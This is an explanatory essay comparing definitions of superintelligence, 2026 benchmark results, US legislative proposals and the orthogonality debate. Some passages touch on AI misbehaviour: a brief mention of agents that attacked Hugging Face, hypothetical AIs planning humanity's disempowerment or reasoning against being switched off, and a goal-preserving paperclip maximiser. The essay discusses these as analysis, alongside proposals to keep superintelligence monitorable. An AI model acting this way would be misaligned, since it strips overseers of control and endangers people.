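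*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), sets an unusually high bar. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. An example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of an entire specialized research field, working on a single problem for ten years. An ASI has to beat such groups reliably, and in perhaps a tenth of the time.

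The experts in this comparison may use only the technology of 2010. Without such a limit, perhaps no machine would ever qualify, because people could in principle build a superintelligence first and then use it to solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues also consider calling a system superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it no longer improves its results. They decide against this, partly because the bar could be much higher still. As AI makes people more capable, people might keep improving the results of even quite powerful systems.

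Organized groups are the best comparison for the argument about superintelligence. People who wanted to stop a dangerous machine would act through governments and companies, so the machine would have to outdo those, not just a single genius.

### At what, and by how much

Few definitions require superiority at every task, because people can already do some tasks perfectly, such as sorting ten cards. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, define a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every sort of prediction and steering problem, at least where human performance leaves substantial room for improvement. Prediction means working out what you will observe before you observe it. Steering is what Yudkowsky earlier called optimization.

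Most other definitions refer to tasks or domains, and whether a system is better at "nearly all" of them depends on how they are divided up. Suppose an AI is superb at everything except remembering what happened last month. It might pass every item on a list of exam questions but fail most items on a list of jobs, because most jobs last for years. Scores based on counting outcomes have the same problem. An imperfect list is enough to exclude AlphaGo, which only plays Go, or AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The hard cases are systems far above human level at most things but oddly weak at a few, and Genewein and colleagues think AI may well develop this unevenly.

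Definitions usually express the size of the lead with an adverb, such as "greatly" or "significantly". The DeepMind paper gives numbers, but only as illustrations. It treats intelligence as a continuum, based on the Legg–Hutter score, and leaves open what score would make a system an AGI or an ASI. It requires only a large difference between the two, because its subject is how AI might get from one to the other. A system that matched human experts at everything without beating them would fall in between, and the paper accepts that this is arguably a form of superintelligence too. Any superintelligence people could build would fall short of AIXI, the far end of the continuum, and would be unable to solve some problems.

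| Definition | Better than whom | At what | By how much | Goals of its own? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good (1965) | Any person, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far" | Not required |
| Bostrom (2014) | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly" | Not required |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Any human | Almost every sort of prediction and steering problem | "Much" | Must be able to steer towards an outcome |
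| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "Significantly" | Not required |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Virtually all tasks | Reliably better, about ten times as fast | Not required |

### A million copies at ten times human speed

Bostrom's 2014 book describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but faster by something like several orders of magnitude. A human mind copied into a computer and running ten thousand times faster than normal could read a book in a few seconds. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing thinker across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in the way that humans are smarter than chimpanzees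 and not just faster.

Suppose a company runs a million copies of an AI that is about as capable as a person, each at ten times human speed. Companies already run many copies of the same language model at once, and Genewein and colleagues say a single ASI may consist of millions of copies.

The company does not have a speed superintelligence, because thinking ten times faster is only one order of magnitude. It doesn't have a quality superintelligence either, since no copy is smarter than a person. But it might have a collective superintelligence, because the copies do ten million person-years of thinking every year, about as much as the workforce of the Netherlands. One of Bostrom's reasons for excluding the scientific community also doesn't apply to the copies, because anyone can have a real-time conversation with one.

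The DeepMind standard requires some arithmetic. Take "tens of thousands" of experts to mean 30,000. Over ten years they put in

30,000 × 10 = 300,000 person-years.

At ten times human speed, 30,000 copies could do the same amount of thinking in one year, which is just fast enough. The company could use the other 970,000 copies to improve on the result.

However, this assumes that each copy is as good as an expert, and the DeepMind paper uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human. Adding more median people doesn't always make up for a lack of expertise. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves over the internet with advice from several strong young players. Voting is a poor way to organize a team, so an AI collective might do better. Unlike human amateurs, one copy could also study a subject for ten years of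 its own time in one calendar year, and the company could then duplicate what it had learned. This would make up for the lack of expertise if a median mind can become an expert in every field with enough study, but that is doubtful.

Copies may also make the same mistakes. If each copy gets 40% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority of a million copies will almost always be right. But if they all get the same 40% wrong, the majority will be wrong as often as a single copy.

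A further difficulty is that thinking faster doesn't make cells grow faster. If a fraction w of a project's time goes on waiting for the physical world, then doing the rest ten times as fast speeds up the whole project by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/10).

If w is one fifth, the project finishes only about 3.6 times as fast. The company would therefore miss the DeepMind target on most experimental science, unless the copies found ways to run fewer experiments or run more of them in parallel. It would come closest to the target in mathematics and software, which involve little waiting.

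Whether the copies satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares's definition depends on whether a million copies count as one mind. If they do, that mind would be much better than any individual at large projects such as designing a computer chip, but it might be no better than the best human at problems that depend on a single difficult insight. Under the Statement on Superintelligence, the result depends on whether "all humans" means each human separately or humanity as a whole. The copies might well outperform each human separately, but they do only as much thinking as ten million workers, which is a small fraction of what humanity does.

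So the same company could own a superintelligence by Bostrom's collective standard but not by several others. The disagreement might not last long. Bostrom argued that any of his three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. A million tireless AI researchers might build a quality superintelligence without being one, which is a version of Good's intelligence explosion. For the argument about superintelligence, whether a system has already passed the threshold may matter less than whether people could still stop it from building one that has.

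The case also doesn't specify what the copies are working towards. They might all be pursuing one goal, or doing a million separate jobs for a million customers.

### Whether a superintelligence needs goals of its own

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that superhuman capability could come from a large set of services, with no single agent in charge. One service might translate documents and another design circuits. Each would do a limited job with limited time and resources, and then stop. The services could cover every task that people want done, including developing new services, so together they could be superhuman at nearly everything. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services".

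Drexler's argument depends on how AI improves. He pointed out that AI research already consists of many separate tasks, such as writing code, choosing training data and testing the results, which developers can automate one by one. Progress would then speed up, because better services would help to build better services, but no system would need to redesign itself, as the machine in Good's story does, or want to. Drexler knew that people could use such services to build powerful agents with long-term goals, but he thought they didn't have to, and that such agents would offer little of value that services could not.

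If Drexler is right, a superintelligence could exist without a final goal. Most of the argument would not apply to it, because that argument concerns whether a superintelligence's final goal is among the few that humans could accept. Bostrom's definition refers to "any intellect", which makes it easy to picture a single mind, but a set of services could achieve the performance it requires.

The usual reply is that customers want agents. The writer Gwern Branwen made this case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), before Drexler's report came out. An AI that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act on it, so a company that lets its AI act directly will be faster and cheaper. Branwen also argued that an AI that chooses its own actions can learn more, because it can choose which information to look for. Some services are also hard to provide without an agent. Someone who asks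 an AI to run a business for a year is buying a system that pursues a goal for that long, makes plans and works around obstacles.

Events since 2019 mostly favour the reply, because companies now sell agents and the systems that attacked Hugging Face were agents. But the DeepMind authors also expect cheap AI to turn much cognitive work into a commodity that customers can buy from interchangeable suppliers, which is close to what Drexler described. One future society of ASIs they imagine is a market of very diverse specialists and generalists. The two pictures are compatible, since agents can buy services. Once services for planning, programming and persuasion exist, someone could build a capable agent by writing a fairly simple program that uses them.

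Drexler is still right that superhuman ability at nearly everything does not logically imply a single goal. The reply about demand is a prediction about what people will build, and it could be wrong if governments or insurers made autonomous agents expensive to run.

Other definitions include independence. In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) scores systems on ten qualities and combines the scores with a weighted geometric mean. One quality is autonomy, which he measures by the number of actions a system takes without interruption. In an ordinary geometric mean, a zero on any quality makes the total zero, so a machine that outthought every research institute but waited for a person to approve each step could score zero. A superintelligence on such a scale is independent by definition, so the scale can't provide evidence that anyone will choose to build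 an independent one.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a less demanding definition. It requires a superintelligence to be good at steering towards an outcome, but a user could have chosen that outcome. They argue separately that training an AI to succeed at difficult tasks tends to produce something that behaves as if it wants things. This separation is an advantage because a critic can accept the definition and still dispute the claim about training.

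### Definitions in law

The US government now uses the term with no threshold. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made intelligence sound fake. A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". The new term covers exactly the technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, according to the full text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. A legal summary on Mondaq explains that federal law defines these as machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a set of human-defined objectives, so the new term includes spam filters.

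Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, called the new name misleading because applying it to today's chatbots blurs a distinction that matters in debates about governing the most advanced systems. For example, someone who reads that an agency is buying "super intelligence" can't tell whether it is buying a chatbot or something that could outthink the researchers in a field.

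The order also gave the president's science and technology adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition reflecting what frontier systems can do. No proposal appears to have become public by the start of December. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order does not say whether the proposal will be public, so the adviser may have submitted one privately. Only Congress could put the definition into the statute. On 29 November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates publicly traded companies, would soon make the term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

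A ban on superintelligence needs a more careful definition, because people have to know what would break the law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Under their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an AI qualifies as superintelligence if its abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. It also qualifies if it could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity.

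The words "match or exceed" put the threshold at about the level of AGI, well below any definition in the table. If Chen is right that AI already has human-level intelligence, the ban would arguably cover systems that companies already sell. When the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September, their wording covered an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. This is narrower than "match or exceed" but still much broader than Bostrom's definition, because a lead of any size in just over half of all domains would be enough. It also doesn't specify which humans are the standard.

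The bill's other test, the ability to disempower humanity, doesn't need a list of domains. It comes closest to what worries people about superintelligence, and it applies whether or not the AI has that goal. The draft treaty that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book similarly defines a superintelligence as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

Nobody can safely test for this ability by letting an AI try. Whether an AI meets the threshold also depends on the state of the world, because better computer security or vaccines could put the same system back below it. The draft treaty deals with the testing problem by limiting the computation developers may use in training. Unauthorized training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors can enforce the ban without measuring an AI's intelligence. But the rule would also stop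 some harmless projects, and it could miss a dangerous system that needed little computation.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won majorities in both chambers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). It also reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Such a rule depends on how companies develop AI, so legislators wouldn't need to agree on what counts as superintelligence.

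### Limits on the gap

In a statement on 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The company thinks these limits should apply even to a perfectly aligned AI, because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the main requirement would be that people can still monitor the system.

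This is a different kind of threshold from those in the definitions, because it sets a maximum lead over humans where they set a minimum. If H is human capability and L is the lead that society currently permits, then an AI's capability C has to satisfy

C ≤ H + L,

and the ceiling rises when either H or L does. To apply such a rule, someone would have to measure people and machines on the same scale. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. The statement gives no human score and no value for the permitted lead, and the company says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

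The proposal to limit even a perfectly aligned AI makes more sense if the AI shares human values but acts on them in ways that people can't follow. People might then get excellent results without being able to check or overrule the decisions behind them, and OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. If "aligned" instead means that the AI does what people want, and people want to stay in control, the limit may seem odd, because the AI would leave them in control at any level of capability.

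A limit would also help if developers wrongly believed an AI was perfectly aligned. The further the AI was ahead of the people checking it, the harder it would be for them to find the mistake, and the less they could do about it.

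## Test results set against the threshold

Computers have played chess better than any human for about two decades. The strongest programs have ratings above 3,500 on the Elo scale, and the highest rating any human has reached is 2,882. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the scale predicts that the stronger player will score an average of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 650 points gives about 0.98. This is a rough figure, because programs mostly earn their ratings against other programs, but nobody doubts who would win. In Go, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in 2016.

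These programs are much better than any human, as most definitions of superintelligence require, but only at one game. AlphaZero later used a single method to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but these are still only three board games.

Unlike most tests of AI, chess ratings have no upper limit, so programs could keep gaining points against each other after they overtook the best humans. Tests of language models are usually a fixed list of problems with a maximum score of 100%. If a model solves nearly all of them, we can't tell from the score whether it is slightly or vastly better than the people it is compared with. To show that a system is superintelligent, a set of tests would have to cover most kinds of thinking and measure performance well above the human level.

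### Puzzle games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar, turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, so players have to explore, work out the goal and reach it. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, chose the difficulty by trying the games on people, who can solve all of them. According to its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another.

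The difference came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The Standard harness carries forward notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compresses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. Similar changes had already helped an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level. With the two settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

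Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that rival developers can't use the Provider Adapter harness. That is a good reason to use the lower score when ranking companies. The higher score seems more relevant for comparing AI with humans, since a person playing a game can remember why they made their last move.

The human baseline comes from the people who took part in the trials. Astra used fewer actions than the median participant on 96% of levels and, according to Live Science, 51.7% fewer per level on average. Action counts can therefore measure performance above the human level, at least until a model finds the shortest possible solution. But the median participant is much easier to beat than Good's cleverest individual. ARC Prize designed the series to measure how far AI still falls short of AGI, so it provides little information about a system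 well beyond AGI. The organization also says that a near-perfect score does not prove AGI, because closed puzzles with fixed rules leave out much of the real world's complexity.

### Mathematics

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the second version of Tier 4. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a more exact score of 97.6%.

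No group of mathematicians appears to have taken the whole test under the conditions the models face, so there is no human score to compare with Astra's. Astra probably did better than any single person would, because someone who can solve a research problem in number theory may be unable to solve one in geometry. However, the problems have known answers, so a perfect score would show only that a model can match what mathematicians can do collectively. Astra's score is also about two points below the maximum, so even a far better model could score only slightly higher.

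Unsolved problems don't have this ceiling. The comparison group is everyone who has tried the problem, and a correct proof shows that the AI did something none of them had done. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture, which dates from the 1970s, is that every network that stays connected if any one link is removed has a set of loops that together use each link exactly twice. Genewein and colleagues mention several other results from AI systems, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and a proposed proof of a conjecture about how much quantum computers can speed up calculations. The proposed proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

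These results are the best evidence that AI can now exceed what human experts have achieved on an important intellectual task. They are hard to turn into a score, though. If a company gives its model 1,000 open problems and announces the 20 it solves, outsiders learn little about the other 980. Open problems also range from ones that mathematicians have failed to solve for generations to ones that have had only a few serious attempts.

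### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert takes to do it. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a range of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that each model tried each task about eight times. METR then fits a logistic curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is

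P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the time a human needs, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so h is called its 50% time horizon. Suppose h is 40 hours and k is 1. The model then has a 67% chance at a 20-hour task, an 80% chance at a 10-hour task and a 33% chance at an 80-hour task. A "40-hour horizon" therefore doesn't mean that the model can be relied on for a week's work.

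OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in the 2025 paper. By early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warned in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking that figure literally. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The tests included few very long tasks, and METR had estimated the human time for many of those instead of measuring it. The model was also passing most of the tests, and METR needs many failures to locate the task length at which a model fails half the time. If a model rarely fails even the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% beyond the data, and one more success or failure can move the estimate by many hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore calls values above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks.

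METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. The new results were published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

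The models did much worse at tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its own researchers graded the designs and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

A time horizon has no fixed maximum, but it measures AI only on tasks that a human expert could finish. A model with an unlimited horizon would succeed at least half the time at anything an expert could do given enough time, but this would not show whether the model could do things that no expert can.

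The DeepMind standard for superintelligence, the work that 30,000 experts do in a decade, comes to 600 million hours at 2,000 working hours a year, or 15 million times a 40-hour week. Going from a 40-hour task to one that long would take about 24 doublings, or about seven years at one doubling every 3.6 months. This is a weak forecast, because the trend could change and nobody can time people on such tasks. A project shared by 30,000 people also differs from a very long job for one person.

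### Ordinary work

AI agents do worse in real research than METR's time horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35%. In METR's tests, by contrast, agents have a 50% success rate on tasks that would take a person about a week.

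In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam blames the way people build benchmarks. Tests need answers that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which favours tidy tasks over the messy ones that make up most jobs. METR's results on judgement support this explanation. OpenAI's figures also suggest that a task's length is a poor guide to its difficulty, since its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

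*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compares AI with human workers more directly. Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch is only one employer, and its employees have the advantage of knowing the organization and its past projects. But a superintelligence should be able to overcome that disadvantage, and the models were compared with competent staff, not with the cleverest person alive.

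### Log-perplexity

Some researchers want a measure that doesn't depend on a list of tasks. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Log-perplexity is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model assigns them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. In base 2, the values of −log(p) are 1, 2 and 3 bits, so the log-perplexity is 2 bits. The perplexity is 2² = 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options.

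On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a post in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this as a shared measure of progress. He describes modern AI development as first training a model to predict a huge body of text and then drawing out the abilities it has acquired. Researchers call the first stage pretraining, and they measure how well it went by the model's log-perplexity on text it has not seen. OpenAI's figures come from its internal codebase, so they mainly reflect how well its models predict code.

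The table shows each figure converted into the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token. The conversion assumes natural logarithms, which are usual in machine learning.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
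| The model that began resolving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

Pachocki says that solutions to long-standing problems began to arrive one after another once OpenAI upgraded to the model at 0.76, even though going from 40% to 47% looks like a small step. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as soon as 2027. Yudkowsky pointed out in response that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. The score can therefore show that a model is better without showing what it can do, so we can't use it to identify where superintelligence would begin.

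Pachocki acknowledges several limits. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. Laboratories also use different data to train and test their models. Even on the same text, the result depends on how a model divides it into tokens. If two models each have a total error of 200 on a passage, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0, although they predict the passage equally well. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, made the same general point about comparing laboratories. Microsoft avoided the problem for its MAI-2 Base by using OpenAI's test data and tokens, and got 0.819, close to the score of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman suggested that companies might in future report the error per byte of text, which doesn't depend on the tokens.

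Log-perplexity also doesn't capture improvements in reasoning. Working through a problem step by step before answering makes models far more capable but leaves their log-perplexity unchanged. A commentary in the newsletter thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though almost three years separate them. Anyone who relied on log-perplexity would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time. The commentary also questions how much of the later jump in mathematics came from better prediction, since nearly everything about the models was improving at once. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be partly an artefact of measurement.

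Nor does anyone know the lowest achievable score. Some text is unpredictable even for an ideal reader, so the error has two parts:

log-perplexity = unavoidable uncertainty in the text + the model's avoidable error.

If the unavoidable error is 0.6, lowering the score from 0.76 to 0.70 cuts the avoidable error by more than a third, from 0.16 to 0.10. If the unavoidable error is 0.3, the same step cuts the avoidable error by only 13%. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the unavoidable error.

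The post gives no human score either. People are poor at guessing the next token, and language models surpassed them several years ago, when the models were still unreliable at simple arithmetic. A better-than-human score at this kind of prediction is therefore weak evidence of superintelligence. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers have objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. A model that predicts human writing well will also predict people's common mistakes.

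### Predicting and steering

Log-perplexity is easy to confuse with Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power because both are minus the logarithm of a probability and can be given in bits. Log-perplexity uses the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. For optimization power, where higher is better, the probability is that things would have turned out at least this well without the agent. A system can predict well without affecting outcomes, as a weather forecaster does.

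The best predictor can be a bad guide to action. Suppose a chess position has two plausible moves, a winning move and a blunder, and 70% of amateurs play the blunder. A model that predicts amateurs as well as possible will give the blunder a probability of 0.7, and its average error will be 0.88 bits. A model that gives the winning move a probability of 0.99 will have an average error of about 4.7 bits. The second model is much worse at predicting amateurs, but it is the better guide for anyone who wants to win.

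Prediction still matters for steering, because an agent has to anticipate what its actions will do. Pachocki argues for log-perplexity on the grounds that better predictors have so far had more ability for later training to draw out. Log-perplexity is therefore indirect evidence of how well a system could steer, and step-by-step reasoning shows how much predictive and steering ability can differ.

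ARC-AGI-3 and METR's tasks come closer to measuring steering, since the model has to bring about a result. A puzzle could also be scored in bits. If a level offers five moves per turn and only one sequence of 20 moves solves it, random play succeeds once in 5^20 tries, so a solution is worth 46.4 bits. It is worth the same when a person finds it, and no machine can score higher, so scoring in bits would not remove the ceiling from a test that people can already complete. ARC Prize reports percentages and action counts, METR reports hours, and no laboratory appears to publish bits of optimization power for its models.

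### Results under each definition

Current models probably meet the lowest threshold, set in Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, which covers an AI that can "match or exceed" humans across a broad range of domains or tasks. Games, research mathematics and software tasks lasting days make up a fairly broad range. A defender of the companies could reply that models that fall short of ordinary employees don't match humans at enough things, and the summary gives no number to settle this.

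No publicly tested model meets Good's definition. It requires a machine to surpass every person at all intellectual activities, so a single clear failure rules a system out, and METR's researchers found one when they graded the models' test designs. The Statement on Superintelligence requires superiority at "essentially all" tasks and Bostrom's definition requires it in "virtually all" domains, so both allow a few exceptions. But judgement is part of most skilled work, including science, management and politics, so a gap in judgement is too large to count as a minor exception.

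Yudkowsky and Soares's definition gives a similar result, although the models have a mixed record on it. They predict text much better than people do, and they steer through unfamiliar puzzles better than the typical person. They are still worse than people at steering real work to a result an employer would accept, and people could themselves do such work much better than they do now.

These negative verdicts depend on the models' failures, so they could change quickly. If models stopped failing at judgement, they would score close to the maximum on most existing tests, and researchers would struggle to tell a system slightly better than humans from one that was "greatly" better. Companies also have newer models that outsiders have not tested.

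The DeepMind standard is the hardest to test because nobody will pay for the human baseline. The closest substitute is the past work of a whole field, so solutions to old open problems in mathematics matter more here than scores on FrontierMath. If a model could reliably solve whichever open problems independent mathematicians chose, that would be strong evidence of superintelligence in mathematics. Every other field would still need testing, and in many of them answers are harder to check than proofs.

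## The argument from the space of possible minds

The argument that few possible AIs would want what humans want is mostly conceptual, because tests of current models can't show what other AIs would want. It starts from a picture of all possible minds as points in a space, with similar minds close together.

The idea of a space of possible minds comes from the British philosopher Aaron Sloman. In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), he argued against looking for a single line between things with minds and things without them. He wanted researchers to explore the many mental abilities that animals and machines can have, and the software-like designs behind them. In *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), Shanahan also includes extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build. Sloman was proposing a way to study minds,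 and the inference from the size of the space to the danger of AI came later.

Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014) treats minds as software and proves that there are infinitely many of them. Counting alone can't determine what share of an infinite set has some property, but Yudkowsky's 2008 version of the argument considers only minds that can be described in a trillion bits, or 125 gigabytes. There are 2^1,000,000,000,000 strings of that length. Yudkowsky argues that a claim about all of these minds has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one of them has some property has that many chances to be true. He thinks people make claims about all AIs mainly because they imagine what they would do in the machine's place. According to Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, the answer to most questions about what an AI would do depends on its design.

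Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their brains would look almost the same, even under a microscope. The two seem very different only because we judge them against the range of human personalities. Bostrom thinks an intelligent alien might be easier to understand than an AI, because the alien would have evolved. It would probably care about things like food, injury and its offspring, and perhaps about its reputation if it belonged to a social species, while an AI need not care about any of these.

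The enormous number in Yudkowsky's argument is weaker evidence than it seems. Most strings of a trillion bits don't describe a mind, and many different strings describe the same one. A claim about all minds can also be true however many minds there are, if there is a reason for it to be true. For example, there are infinitely many multiples of four, and all of them are even. The warning against claims about all minds also applies to pessimists who say "no AI would care about us." We can't learn anything about goals from the size of the space without knowing whether a mind's goals are linked to its intelligence.

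### Any goal with any level of intelligence

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve things. His main argument is that a search for the best plan can serve any goal.

A simple planner shows why. For each action a, it predicts how likely each outcome x is. It then picks the action with the highest value of

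Σ P(x | a) · U(x), summing over all outcomes x,

where U gives each outcome a score. The planner's intelligence lies in its predictions P and in how well it searches through the possible actions. Its goal is U. If a programmer replaces a U that counts cured patients with one that counts paperclips, the planner knows just as much chemistry as before and plans just as well.

Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to represent a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. These exceptions offer little reassurance, because a goal like making paperclips is neither complicated nor self-defeating.

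The planner shows only that such combinations are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people replace this modest thesis with a stronger one when they argue that AI is dangerous, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. That is a fair complaint about how people use the thesis, but it doesn't show that the thesis is false.

### Would a superintelligence reconsider its goal?

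Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a more basic objection, which is that the argument for existential risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. In the claim that a superintelligence would escape human control, it means general intelligence, something like a human mind but better. In the claim that intelligence can go with any goal, it means only instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving whatever goal one has. Müller and Cannon accept each claim in its own sense but argue that the two don't combine into a valid argument.

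Using one sense of "intelligence" throughout doesn't seem to help. Humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, so an AI with much more general intelligence should be able to do so too. A person raised to value only paperclips might eventually reconsider. If the AI has only instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon ask why it would be dangerous. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human, but it has no information about the world beyond the board. A Go program could threaten people only if it could reason about things outside the game and realize, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. But if it could do that, it's unclear why it wouldn't also ask whether winning at Go matters.

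Müller and Cannon give the example of an imaginary "AlphaGo+++". In the usual argument, this system can think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning", but it never concludes that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things are more important than Go. Müller and Cannon find this line between possible and impossible thoughts arbitrary. But they accept that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could cause enormous damage if people designed or used it badly.

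The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that the argument requires only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligence could think about promises, but being able to consider a statement is different from coming to believe it. A more intelligent system is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because it is false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", it is also false that keeping a promise is always better than breaking it, and a very intelligent Go player would see that.

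Reconsidering a goal also requires a standard for comparing it with the alternatives. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips wonders whether to care about ecosystems instead. It expects 10^20 paperclips if it keeps its goal and 10^12 if it switches. It still wants paperclips while it is deciding, so it keeps its goal.

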